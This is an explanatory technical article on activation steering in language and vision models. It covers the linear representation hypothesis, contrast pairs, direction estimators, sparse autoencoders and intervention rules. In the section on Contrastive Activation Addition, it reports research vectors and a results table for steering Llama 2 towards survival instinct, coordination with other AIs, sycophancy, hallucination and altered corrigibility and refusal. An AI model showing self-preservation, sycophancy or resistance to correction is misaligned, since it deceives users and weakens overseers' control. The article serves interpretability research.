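# Steering language and vision models along linear directions in their activations

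## How a concept can be a direction inside a model

Activation steering changes what a neural network does by altering the numbers it computes while it runs. A researcher chooses a concept, such as positive sentiment, honesty or negation, finds a direction in the network's internal state associated with it, and moves the state along that direction. The weights, the parameters learned in training, don't change. The technique applies to language models and to models that handle images, such as CLIP, which matches pictures with text, and multimodal language models, which take images and text as input and answer in text.

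### Activations and the residual stream

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. Most current models are transformers, and *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes these in terms that steering research also uses. Each token has a vector, called the residual stream, that the model's layers update. Attention layers copy information from the streams of some tokens into those of others, while the layers between them, small networks called MLPs, process each token separately. Both kinds of layer add their output to the stream, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the token's original vector and everything the earlier layers have added. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the vector into a score for every possible next token.

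An activation is the list of numbers that a network computes for one token at one layer. Many image models compute activations for patches, which are small squares of the picture, instead of tokens. The residual stream has hundreds of entries in small language models and tens of thousands in large ones. GPT-2-XL, used in early steering experiments, has 1,600.

Each layer adds its output to the residual stream. An experimenter can steer the model by adding a vector in the same way, and later layers receive the sum. Elhage and colleagues note that added information persists unless a later layer removes it, and they saw hints that some components do remove information. A vector added at an early layer therefore may or may not reach the output intact.

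### Dot products and cosines

A direction here means a vector of length 1 that stands for a concept. For example, a toy model with two-number activations might have a direction v = (0.6, 0.8) and an activation a = (2, 1). The dot product multiplies matching entries and adds the results, which gives 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. Because v has length 1, this number is how far a extends along v. Cosine similarity divides the dot product by the lengths of both vectors, which gives 2 / 2.24, or about 0.89. It ranges from 1 (same direction) through 0 (perpendicular) to −1 (opposite). Doubling a to (4, 2) doubles the dot product but leaves the cosine at 0.89, because it depends only on the angle between the vectors.

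Adding 3v to a gives (3.8, 3.4), whose dot product with v is 5, exactly 3 more than before. The added vector, 3v, is the steering vector, and 3 is the steering strength. The activation's dot product with the perpendicular direction (−0.8, 0.6) is −1 both before and after the addition. The hope behind steering is to change one concept in this way without changing the others.

### How CLIP ranks images for a text query

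In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained CLIP on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. CLIP's image encoder and text encoder each turn a whole input into a single vector, called its embedding, and both kinds of embedding are in the same space. At every training step, the researchers took 32,768 pairs, computed the cosine similarity of every image with every text, and adjusted both encoders to raise the similarity of true pairs and lower that of mismatched ones.

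Such a model can search a photo collection by embedding the query with its text encoder and each photo with its image encoder, then ranking the photos by their cosine similarity to the query. It can classify an image by ranking candidate texts, such as "A photo of a cat", by their similarity to the image. On ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition, CLIP reached 76.2% accuracy without using any of the 1.28 million labelled training images.

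Radford and colleagues point out that in this procedure the text encoder in effect produces the weights of a linear classifier. A caption's embedding is a direction, and an image scores well if its embedding points in nearly the same direction. Because the cosine ignores length, a change to a query's final embedding can reorder the photos only by changing its direction. A negation cue (a word such as "no", "not" or "without") can therefore affect the ranking only through the direction of that one vector.

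### The linear representation hypothesis

Why should a concept correspond to a direction at all? The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that it does. Chris Olah, writing in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), breaks the claim into two parts. "Composition as Addition" means that a model represents several concepts at once by adding their vectors. "Intensity as Scaling" means that a stronger presence of a concept is a longer vector in the same direction. Together they give a simple formula for an activation h:

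h = x₁v₁ + x₂v₂ + x₃v₃ + …

Each v is the direction of a concept, and each x is how strongly that concept is present. If the formula holds, steering means changing one x. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) gives much the same formula, with each concept's strength included in its vector. Olah adds that earlier statements of the hypothesis confused it with a separate claim, that every concept occupies only one dimension. Some concepts, such as the days of the week, seem to lie on a circle, and Olah's two conditions allow some shapes of this kind.

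A stream with 1,600 entries has room for only 1,600 directions that are all perpendicular to one another, and a language model surely represents more concepts than that. Many more directions fit if they only have to be nearly perpendicular. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) shows mathematically that the number can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, even if a linear readout must be able to recover each concept. Because the directions overlap a little, a push along one also slightly shifts the readings of others. Sparse autoencoders are auxiliary networks that learn, without labels, a large set of directions such that each activation is a sum of a few of them. One that Anthropic trained yielded 13 million of these directions, or features.

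The hypothesis has a strong version, that all concepts are directions, and a weak version, that some are. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) argue that counterexamples have undermined the strong version, while the weak one can't be disproved because any failure can be attributed to a concept that isn't one of the "some". They want researchers to state the claim for one concept, one model, one place in that model and one set of test inputs. An experiment they discuss, on a small transformer that had learned the board game Othello from records of moves, shows why the concept needs to be specified. Linear classifiers identified black and white stones from the model's activations with only 62–75% accuracy, but reached 99% when the categories were "my" stones and "your" stones. The model did represent the board as a set of directions, but in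 terms of whose stones they were rather than their colour, which the experimenters had tried first. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, treats the hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, which seems about right.

### From word arithmetic to steering

The idea that a concept can be a direction is older than transformers. Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013), in *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, examined the word vectors of a small recurrent language model. The offset from "apples" to "apple" was nearly the same as the offset from "cars" to "car", and "King − Man + Woman" was very close to "Queen". On 8,000 grammatical analogy questions, this arithmetic gave the right word almost 40% of the time, compared with a small fraction of a percent for guessing, even though nobody had trained the model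 on analogies. The paper's lasting contribution was the method of subtracting two vectors that differ in one respect, which cancels whatever they share.

In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) applied the idea to the hidden layers of image classifiers, using any concept for which someone could collect pictures. To get a direction for "striped", they ran photos of striped things and random photos through the network, trained a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations, and took the vector perpendicular to the boundary, which they called a concept activation vector. They then calculated the share of zebra photos for which an infinitesimal step along this vector would raise the network's score for "zebra". Any set of pictures, even a random one, yields some vector, so they repeated the training, typically 500 times, and discarded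 concepts whose results were inconsistent. A direction also picks up whatever tends to accompany the concept in its examples. When they sorted photos of stripes by a vector for "CEO", pinstripes ranked highest, perhaps because of the suits and ties in the CEO pictures.

Activation addition pushes the activations by a finite amount instead of a vanishingly small one. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) built a steering vector from a single contrast pair, which is two inputs that differ only in the concept of interest. They ran the prompts "Love" and "Hate" through a model and subtracted the "Hate" activations from the "Love" activations at a chosen layer. They then multiplied the difference by a strength and added the result to the residual stream while the model processed a different prompt. Steered towards love, the model continued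 "I hate you because" with a declaration of devotion. Adding a wedding vector at the best layer of GPT-2-XL raised the share of completions containing wedding words from about 2% to more than 90%. With many pairs, the steering vector can instead be the mean difference, which is the average activation on examples with the concept minus the average on examples without it.

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, extended this work to concepts such as honesty, power-seeking and emotion, usually using 5 to 128 examples for each. They also described four kinds of evidence that a direction matters: it predicts the concept on new inputs, shifting activations along it changes the model's behaviour, removing it impairs that behaviour, and then restoring it repairs the damage. Many papers run only one or two of these tests.

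### Reading a concept and changing it

A linear probe is a linear classifier trained to read a property from a model's activations. Its success is evidence that the activations encode the property, but not that the model uses the property to produce its output. Lee and colleagues complain that work on the hypothesis often conflates the two. Zou and colleagues found that a model's activations can contain information that its answers don't reflect. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the largest LLaMA-2 chat model gave the highest probability to the correct answer only 29.9% of the time. Using a truthfulness direction in the same model's activations to choose answers gave the correct one 65.9% to 69.8% of the time, depending on which examples were used to find the direction.

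Geometry also explains why a good direction for reading a concept can be a poor one for steering it. Suppose that a model's output depends on gender through the dot product with g = (1, 0), and on whether the text is French through the dot product with f = (0.6, 0.8). The dot product with g then measures gender exactly, but adding g to an activation also raises the French reading by 0.6. Adding (0.8, −0.6) instead raises the gender reading by 0.8 and leaves the French reading unchanged. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) proves more generally that a steering vector that changes only its target must be perpendicular to the reading directions of all the concepts that can vary independently of that target. A probe does not have to meet this condition. If French texts in its training data were mostly about men, it could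 learn to use the language as a clue to gender.

Park and colleagues also show that whether two concept directions are perpendicular can depend on an arbitrary choice of coordinates. A language model's predictions depend only on dot products between its final activations and its word vectors. Stretching the word vectors along one axis and shrinking the activations along it to compensate changes the cosines between concept directions but leaves every prediction the same. Training therefore does not single out the ordinary cosine as the meaningful one. CLIP is an exception because its training used the cosine between images and texts directly. Park and colleagues propose a substitute, estimated from the model's vocabulary, under which independent concepts are perpendicular and the reading and steering directions coincide. Their proof covers only the last layer, whereas probes and steering tend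 to work best in the middle layers. Lee and colleagues list this mismatch as an open problem.

The same caution applies to vision models. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) points out that a classifier may separate a concept's values well even when there is no consistent direction along which to change the concept.

### Steering compared with prompting and fine-tuning

Prompting changes the input and fine-tuning changes the weights through further training, while steering leaves both alone and changes the activations in between. Steering is easy to switch off, but it requires access to the model's internals. Turner and colleagues argued that prompts are unreliable and that fine-tuning can damage other abilities. They also suspected that if the training text never combined certain traits, such as eloquence and mathematical content, steering could bring them out together when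 no prompt could. In their tests, steering lowered a toxicity score for the model OPT modestly, from 0.134 to 0.112, while a prompting baseline raised it to 0.200, but the steered text was less fluent than the model's ordinary output. On the newer LLaMA-3, the score fell only from 0.114 to 0.108. Both models are small and old by now, so these results are weak evidence about current ones. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) treats prompting and steering as more closely related. In its account, examples in a prompt act as evidence for a concept, and steering changes the odds assigned to the concept before any evidence. In its experiments, the effect of steering was roughly linear at small strengths and tapered off at larger ones.

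### Two senses of "out of distribution"

An input is out of distribution if it is unlike some reference set of examples. In steering, that set can be either the examples used to build the direction or the data used to train the model. Legal questions may be common in a language model's training data and still be very different from the film reviews used to build a sentiment vector. Zou and colleagues built a truthfulness direction from fifty science exam questions and found that it still worked on the misconceptions in TruthfulQA. Such transfer is not guaranteed. Lee and colleagues note that GloVe, a well-known earlier set of word vectors, scored 75% on an early analogy test but under 30% on a larger one.

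A separate problem is that inputs can differ from the model's own training data. Captions in CLIP's training set are rarely a single word, so a bare class name is an unusual input. Radford and colleagues raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.3 percentage points just by putting "A photo of a" before the class name. If someone builds a direction from bare class names and applies it to other bare class names, the new inputs resemble the examples used to build the direction, but both sets are unusual for CLIP.

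Either kind of distance can change the effect of steering. Steerability measures this effect as a slope, the rate at which the model's tendency towards a behaviour rises as the steering strength increases. On some inputs, called anti-steerable, the slope is negative, so steering towards the behaviour produces less of it.

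## Finding a direction from contrasting examples

To build a steering vector, a researcher writes contrast pairs, picks a token position and a layer, records the activations there, estimates a direction from them, and tests it on pairs not used in the estimate. Each step involves choices, so two people steering the same behaviour in the same model can end up with vectors that point in quite different directions.

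### From contrast pairs to activations

Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) introduced a popular version of this procedure in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*. They made their pairs from multiple-choice questions with two answers, one showing a behaviour and the other its opposite. For corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction, one question was whether the model consents to a change that would make it use more slang. Answer (A) was "Yes, I consent to this change" and answer (B) was a refusal. They appended "(A)" to the question for the positive prompt and "(B)" for the negative one. The two prompts differ in a single token, so most of what the activations encode about the question cancels in the subtraction. They built vectors the same way for six other behaviours, including refusal, hallucination and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

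*Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering* (Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues, 2025) also used pairs, comparing inputs with and without an instruction, such as one about the output format. For negation, a pair could be "a beach with a dog" and "a beach without a dog". "A beach" and "a beach without a dog" would be a worse pair, because the captions also differ in length and in whether they mention a dog.

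The token position matters because in Llama 2, as in most language models, a token's activations depend only on that token and those before it. The two prompts are identical up to the answer letter, so the difference between their activations is zero before that point. Panickssery and colleagues recorded activations at the letter itself. When they let the model continue past the letter, it usually justified the chosen answer, even if it would normally have disagreed with that answer. This is some evidence that the activations at the letter represent the behaviour as well as the letter.

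To see which layers represent a behaviour, they plotted the recorded activations in two dimensions. The points always separated by letter. From about a third of the way through the model they also separated by behaviour, and for refusal in the 7-billion-parameter model this happened suddenly at layer 10. They also added each vector at one layer at a time and measured the effect on 50 held-out questions per behaviour. The effect was largest around layer 13 in the 7-billion-parameter model and usually at layer 14 or 15 in the 13-billion-parameter one. A vector from layer 13 also worked when added at other layers, even better at some earlier ones, but its effect dropped steeply around layer 17.

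Panickssery and colleagues used the same steering strength at every layer in these tests, which they acknowledge could skew the choice of the best layer. They also chose the layer using the same questions on which they reported results, which probably makes the reported effects a little too large. Choosing the layer on a third set of questions would have avoided this.

### Five estimators

Given n pairs, let a⁺ᵢ and a⁻ᵢ be the activations on the positive and negative members of pair i, and let dᵢ = a⁺ᵢ − a⁻ᵢ be their difference. An estimator is a rule that turns these activations into a direction.

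The mean difference is the simplest:

v = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ) / n

Adding the mean difference to every negative activation brings them closer to their positive partners, in average squared distance, than adding any other single vector. Averaging also reduces the influence of any one pair, which is why Panickssery and colleagues preferred hundreds of pairs to the single pair that Turner and colleagues had used. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2025) derives a variant from a statistical model of the activations. This variant normalises the differences before adding them up, which limits the influence of pairs with unusually large differences.

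Principal component analysis looks for the axis along which data vary most. Applied to the differences, it picks the unit vector u that maximises

(u·d₁)² + (u·d₂)² + … + (u·dₙ)²

If the members of each pair differ mainly in the concept, this axis should be close to the concept's direction. Since u and −u give the same total, the researcher has to use the labels to decide which end is positive. Standard software also starts by subtracting the average of the data, which here is the mean difference. This removes most of the signal unless the researcher has already reversed the order within about half the pairs.

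In the most common kind of linear probe, logistic regression, the predicted probability that the concept is present is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·a + b))

Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b to make the true labels as probable as possible, usually with a penalty on large weights. The direction is w divided by its length. If the activations in both classes follow normal distributions with the same covariance matrix Σ, the best w is proportional to Σ⁻¹(μ⁺ − μ⁻), where μ⁺ and μ⁻ are the class averages. Σ records how much each entry varies and how the entries vary together, so multiplying by Σ⁻¹ corrects the mean difference for the correlations between entries.

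A sparse autoencoder has two parts:

f = σ(W_enc a + b_enc)

â = W_dec f + b_dec

The encoder turns an activation a into a long list f of feature strengths, most of them zero, and σ ensures that none is negative. The decoder rebuilds the activation as a sum of feature directions, which are the columns of W_dec, weighted by their strengths. To steer, a researcher finds a feature whose description matches the concept, or one that is more active on the positive examples, and adds its column to the activation. The encoder's weights for detecting each feature are separate from the decoder's, so a sparse autoencoder has one direction for detecting a concept and another for adding it.

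The fifth estimator starts from the output. The researcher collects prompts xᵢ with responses yᵢ that show the desired behaviour, freezes the model's weights, and uses gradient descent to find the vector v that minimises

−[log p(y₁ | x₁, v) + … + log p(yₙ | xₙ, v)]

where p(y | x, v) is the probability of the response when v is added to the activations. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026), an evaluation suite for steering methods, includes this estimator along with several relatives. One of them, ReFT-r1, trains a direction to detect a concept and to steer towards it at the same time.

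*Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the target responses with preferences. Preference training takes two responses to the same prompt and raises the probability of the preferred one relative to the other. If x is the prompt, v the steering vector, y⁺ the response with the concept and y⁻ the one without it, a simple objective is to make log p(y⁺ | x, v) − log p(y⁻ | x, v) large. Training only to imitate y⁺ also reinforces anything else that makes y⁺ more likely, such as its general style, while the comparison cancels whatever the two responses share. The paper's method, RePS, trains in both directions, so that the same intervention can introduce a concept or suppress it.

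### A worked example

The estimators can disagree even with unlimited data. Suppose activations have two entries, and the negative examples average (0, 0) while the positive ones average (2, 0), so the mean difference is (2, 0). In both classes, each entry has variance 1, and the correlation between the entries is 0.8.

The covariance matrix has rows (1, 0.8) and (0.8, 1). Multiplying its inverse by the mean difference, (2, 0), gives (2, −1.6) / 0.36, which points along (1, −0.8). This is the direction of the best linear classifier, and it lies about 39 degrees from the mean difference.

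The classifier uses the second entry, even though its average is the same in both classes, because it helps cancel noise. When the first entry is high by chance, the second tends to be high too, so subtracting 0.8 times the second removes much of that chance variation. The class averages are still 2 apart, but the standard deviation within each class falls from 1 to 0.6. If the activations are normally distributed and the classes are equally common, a classifier along (1, −0.8) is right 95% of the time, compared with 84% for one along the mean difference.

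Steering with the mean difference moves an average negative activation to (2, 0), the positive average. Steering along the classifier's direction until the first entry has moved by the same amount gives (2, −1.6). Among positive examples whose first entry is 2, the second averages 0 with a standard deviation of 0.6, so −1.6 is almost 2.7 standard deviations below average. The probe wouldn't detect this, since its reading there is 3.28, well above the positive average of 2. A smaller step of (1.22, −0.98) raises the reading to 2, but it moves the first entry only 61% of the way to the positive average.

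Principal component analysis of the differences gives another direction. If the pairs are unrelated draws from the two classes, the first component lies about 19 degrees from the mean difference, on the opposite side from the classifier's direction. If the software first subtracts the average difference, the first component is (1, 1), which is 45 degrees from the mean difference and reflects only the correlated noise. With closely matched pairs, much of the noise cancels within each pair, and the first component computed without subtracting the average moves towards the mean difference.

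The example also omits what the rest of the model does with the two entries. The unusual value of −1.6 is harmless if later layers ignore the second entry, but steering has a side effect if they use it for something else. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, a note on transformer architecture, explains why we can't determine which is true from the architecture alone. Steering changes the inputs to later layers, and their outputs then change in nonlinear ways. The note concludes that only results can justify trusting a steering vector.

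Four of the five estimators use only activations or the autoencoder's reconstruction of them. Gradient training accounts for the later layers because it measures how v changes the output. That makes it a natural choice for steering, but it can also find a vector that works for the wrong reason, for example by raising the probability of a few words that are common in the training responses.

### What else gets into the direction

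Any difference between the positive and negative examples that recurs across pairs ends up in the direction. In the multiple-choice format, the clearest case is the answer letter. Suppose that the positive answer is (A) in a share p of the pairs, and that the activation at the letter is the sum of a part for the behaviour and a part for the letter. The mean difference is then

(behaviour difference) + (2p − 1) × (activation for A − activation for B)

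If the positive answer is always (A), the vector contains the whole difference between the letters, and adding it may simply make the model more likely to answer "A". If the positive answer is (A) in 60% of pairs, a fifth of that difference remains, and at 50% it disappears. *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* (Mayne, Yang and Mahdi, 2024) describes a version of the method that assigns the letters at random for each pair. With 340 pairs, the size of the paper's corrigibility dataset, random assignment would typically leave about 5% of the letter difference in the vector. Making (A) the positive answer in exactly half of the pairs removes this remainder.

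Length and style are harder to balance because they can differ in more ways. If the honest answers in a dataset are longer than the dishonest ones, the honesty direction will partly represent length. If every refusal begins with an apology, steering towards refusal may produce apologies. Researchers can match the pairs on such properties or include some pairs that reverse the usual association, but only for properties they have thought of.

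Checking which tokens in ordinary text have activations that point along the vector can help show what it represents. Panickssery and colleagues found that their refusal vector aligned with activations on "I cannot help" and "I strongly advise against", and pointed away from those on "hack into your friend's Instagram account". This is consistent with the vector representing refusal, but a vector for stock refusal phrases could produce much the same pattern.

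Shuffling the labels checks whether a result could be due to chance. The researcher randomly swaps the positive and negative members of the pairs, estimates the direction again, and repeats this many times. Linear probes need this check because they can fit almost any labelling when activations have many entries. In a residual stream with 1,600 entries, a linear classifier can perfectly separate up to 1,601 points under any labelling, unless the points happen to line up in a special way. Perfect accuracy on a few hundred training examples is therefore no evidence that the probe has found a concept, and only accuracy on held-out pairs counts. Shuffling doesn't detect confounds. If the positive answers are always longer, shuffling breaks the labels' link with length as well as with the concept, so a direction that tracks only length would still score much better than the shuffled ones.

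Comparing against random directions shows whether any push of the same size would have had the same effect. *Evaluating hidden directions on the utility dataset*, a comparison on an internet forum, tests directions from principal components, class averages and logistic regression on classification, steering and removal, and includes a random direction as a baseline. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any given concept, so it is rather easy to beat. Vectors from shuffled labels, rescaled to the same length, are harder to beat because they are differences between real activations and so lie along directions in which the model's activations vary.

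### Comparing estimators with one another and with prompts

AxBench (2025) is a large benchmark that compares methods for detecting a concept in text and steering towards it, using the Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. The mean difference was among the best methods for detection. Prompting worked best for steering, followed by fine-tuning. Sparse autoencoders were not competitive on either task, while ReFT-r1 did fairly well on both.

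The mean difference's success at detection is consistent with the worked example, where the probe detected better, because that example assumed a known covariance matrix. For activations with 1,600 entries, this matrix has about 1.28 million distinct numbers, which a few hundred examples can't determine. A probe may then correct for correlations that occur only by chance in its training data, whereas the mean difference needs just one average per entry.

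The poor result for sparse autoencoders may have more to do with how features were chosen than with the directions themselves. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) selected and labelled features with a supervised procedure and came close to the performance of LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added weights. They also found that the features didn't need to be especially sparse to steer well. This only partly answers the poor result, because a main attraction of sparse autoencoders was that they find concepts without labels. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) criticises AxBench for taking its concepts from descriptions of sparse autoencoder features instead of defining behaviours explicitly, and for not supplying pairs of preferred and dispreferred responses for training. Many people who want to steer a model care more about behaviours such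 as sycophancy than about the kind of concept those descriptions pick out.

Panickssery and colleagues had judged steering more favourably relative to prompting. On the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 Chat, they compared their vectors with system prompts, which tell the model how to respond. The table gives the average probability of the answer that shows the behaviour, over 50 held-out questions.

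| Behaviour | Neither | Vector only | Prompt only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination with other AIs | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| Corrigibility | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| Hallucination | 0.54 | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.87 |
| Preference for immediate reward | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Survival instinct | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.78 |
| Sycophancy | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Refusal | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.92 |

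The vector alone did better than the prompt alone on four of the seven behaviours, and using both beat the prompt alone on five. Adding the sycophancy vector slightly lowered sycophancy in this test. The format probably favoured the vectors, because the test questions looked just like those used to make the vectors, and the score depended on a single letter. AxBench judges free text, where a method can also fail by making the text incoherent. Panickssery and colleagues say they tried only a few prompts and that better ones might exist.

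Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) compared steering with prompting for controlling the topic, sentiment, toxicity and readability of summaries. Steering changed these properties more than prompting did, but at high strengths it caused repetition and invented facts. Prompting kept the summaries good, and combining the two methods gave the best control. So prompting seems to be the better default when quality matters and the model understands the instruction, and adding a steering vector can increase its effect.

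Why would a prompt do better than a vector meant to have the same effect? *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) treats a prompt as an intervention on activations. Take a response that the model wrote under a steering prompt, and run the same response again after the original prompt. At every response token,

activation with the steering prompt = activation without it + Δ

This Δ can differ from token to token, while a steering vector is the same at every token. The paper trains simple interventions, whose strength depends on the position, to imitate Δ. Such a method changes both the estimator and the form of the intervention, from a fixed vector to one with variable strength.

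*Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) lists four separate choices in a trained steering method: the form of the intervention, the training objective, the location in the model, and settings such as the strength. Many comparisons change several of these at once. If a method with a variable strength and a preference objective beats a mean difference, we can't tell which of the two changes helped. A fair test of estimators would add every vector at the same layer and tokens, and tune the strength for each one with equal care. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) points out that a very flexible intervention can overfit the training examples, while a very restricted one may be unable to produce the required change. It also finds that for many behaviours the differences dᵢ point in conflicting directions, in which case even their best average is a poor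 summary.

### Why a sparse autoencoder can misdescribe a steering vector

A sparse autoencoder breaks activations into features that people can often interpret. Mayne and colleagues used one to examine what a corrigibility steering vector for Gemma 2 2B contains, and found two reasons why the results can mislead.

The encoder is designed for ordinary activations, so it can give misleading results for a steering vector. Ordinary activations contain some components that are present whatever the text is about. Along the direction of feature 4888, these components are strongly negative, and the encoder adds a constant of about 86 to bring the total back to around zero. Subtracting one activation from another to make a steering vector removes these components, but the encoder still adds the constant, so the feature looks very active even though the vector hardly involves it. Mayne and colleagues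 confirmed this by giving the encoder a vector of zeros. Feature 4888 had a strength of 89.06 for the zero vector and 95.04 for the corrigibility vector, and most of the other top features were the same for both. Scaling the steering vector up to the length of a normal activation didn't help, because scaling can't restore the missing components.

The other problem is that the encoder can't output negative numbers. Suppose a feature has strength 0 on the positive examples and 3 on the negative ones. The steering vector should contain −3 of it, but the encoder gives 0, as if the feature were irrelevant. Of the features that were active on the corrigibility prompts, 51.2% were more active on the negative ones, so this affects much of the vector. The lack of negative numbers can also make the encoder give unrelated features a positive strength. Feature 3517 was rarely active on either kind of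 prompt, but its direction has a cosine of −0.82 with that of feature 14004, which was strongly active on the negative prompts. Because the vector points away from 14004, it points towards 3517, and the decomposition wrongly includes 3517.

Mayne and colleagues suggest decomposing the positive and negative activations separately and then subtracting the feature strengths. The encoder would then receive only normal activations, and the differences could be negative. However, each pair needs two decompositions, and the result includes the errors of both.

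Shukla, in *Behavior Is Not Representation*, reasoned that if steering vectors encode concepts, decomposing them should recover the matching features more often than chance. Across 950 concepts, four steering methods and five layers of the same Gemma model, the matching feature appeared among the top 20 at most 0.4% of the time. This counts against the idea that a vector that steers towards a concept must consist mainly of that concept's feature. But the rate would be low even for vectors that did contain the matching features if the encoder's constants or its ban on negative numbers kept those features out of the results. Parts of a vector may also contribute little to its effect. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) found that perpendicular changes to a vector left it almost equally effective.

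## Changing activations while the model runs

Researchers can move an activation along a direction in several ways, which affect the rest of the activation differently. Let h be one token's activation at one layer, and let w be a direction for positive sentiment, perhaps built from kind and hostile film reviews. In a two-number example, h = (3, 4) and w = (1, 0). The first entry of h is then the sentiment reading, w·h = 3, and the second stands for everything else about the token. The length of h, written ‖h‖, is 5.

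### Five ways to intervene

The simplest intervention adds a vector:

h' = h + sw

With a steering strength of s = 2, the result is (5, 4), and a negative s pushes towards negative sentiment. Every token gets the same push, even if the text was already positive.

Removing the component along the direction takes away whatever sentiment reading the token had:

h' = h − (w·h)w

The example becomes (0, 4). Removal doesn't necessarily make the text neutral. If ordinary text has an average reading of 2, a reading of 0 is unusually negative, and moving the reading to 2 would neutralise the text better.

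Doing so means setting the feature to a fixed value t:

h' = h + (t − w·h)w

With t = 5, the result is again (5, 4). But a token at (1, 4) also ends up at (5, 4), whereas adding 2w would take it only to (3, 4). With a sparse autoencoder, the feature strength computed by the encoder replaces w·h, and the feature's decoder column replaces w. Adding only the difference to h keeps the part of the activation that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. Since the feature's encoder and decoder directions differ, encoding h' again may not give exactly t.

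Rotation turns the activation towards the direction without changing its length:

h' = ‖h‖(cos θ · w + sin θ · v)

Here θ is the target angle from w, and v is the unit vector along the part of h perpendicular to w. The example vector starts about 53 degrees from w. Rotating it to 30 degrees gives (4.33, 2.5), which still has length 5, but the second entry has shrunk from 4 to 2.5.

Angular Steering, a method by Vu and Nguyen, rotates only the part of the activation that lies in one fixed plane. *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy* (2026) describes removal as the special case in which θ is 90 degrees, which is true only of the component along w. In the example, removal gives (0, 4) and rotation gives (0, 5). The paper also points out that the method leaves the activation at the same angle in the plane whatever the input. This works for a yes-or-no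 behaviour such as refusal, but less well for sycophancy or sentiment, which come in degrees.

The fifth rule, which researchers have used to steer CLIP towards negation, mixes the activation with a rescaled copy of the direction:

h' = (1 − a)h + a‖h‖w

With a = 0.13, the first entry becomes 0.87 × 3 + 0.13 × 5 = 3.26 and the second 0.87 × 4 = 3.48. The result, (3.26, 3.48), has length 4.77. The rule scales the direction to the activation's length before mixing them, but it preserves length only approximately, because a weighted average of two equally long vectors is shorter than either unless they point the same way. If h were perpendicular to w, mixing would shorten it by 12%.

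Each application of mixing keeps 87% of what was there, so after twelve successive layers only 0.87¹², or 19%, of the original content would remain if later layers added nothing. The example would end near (4.03, 0.75), which is almost pure sentiment. Real layers do add content, and content added halfway through is mixed only six times, which leaves 43% of it. But they compute it from activations that are already steered, so they may not restore what the mixing removed. Adding 2w at each of twelve layers would instead give (27, 4), which is less safe than the unchanged second entry makes it look.

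### What normalisation does to a push

In most current language models, each attention layer and each MLP rescales its input to a standard size before using it. A common version, RMSNorm, computes

n(h) = √d · h / ‖h‖

where d is the number of entries, and then multiplies each entry by a learned constant. An older version, LayerNorm, also subtracts the average entry first. Either way, a layer's input depends on the direction of the activation and hardly at all on its length.

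In the example, h points along (0.6, 0.8). Adding 2w turns it to (0.78, 0.62). Adding 20w gives (23, 4), which points along (0.985, 0.17). The second entry is still 4 in the residual stream, but the next layer receives it at about a fifth of its former size relative to the length of the whole vector. Adding a large multiple of w therefore weakens the topic, the grammar and everything else the activation encodes.

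Too large a push produces incoherent output partly because, as the strength grows, the normalised activations of all the steered tokens approach the same vector. Attention uses vectors computed from these activations to determine which earlier tokens to copy from. When the activations are nearly identical, little except position distinguishes the tokens, and the model's predictions stop depending much on the preceding words. A model steered too hard towards positive sentiment might repeat "wonderful" instead of praising anything in particular. Output can degrade well before that point, because later layers receive combinations of concepts that never occurred in training and that they were therefore not trained to handle.

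Because of normalisation, the effect of a steering strength also depends on the length of the activation. Adding 2w to (3, 4) raises the cosine with w from 0.6 to 0.78, but adding it to (30, 40) raises it only to 0.62. So a strength that works in one model or layer can be far too weak or too strong in another.

### Separating angle from length

Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, propose replacing the single strength with two numbers: γ, the cosine between the steered activation and the concept direction, and β, the steered activation's length relative to the original. Adding a vector changes both at once, by amounts that differ from token to token.

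They tested this on sentiment, truthfulness and toxicity in seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. For each concept they first trained linear probes on ordinary activations, on activations rescaled to length 1, and on the length alone. The probes on rescaled activations did almost as well as those on ordinary ones, while the probes on length alone were barely better than guessing. So for these concepts the information is in the angle. This is unsurprising, because normalisation at the next layer's input would mostly remove a concept stored only in the length.

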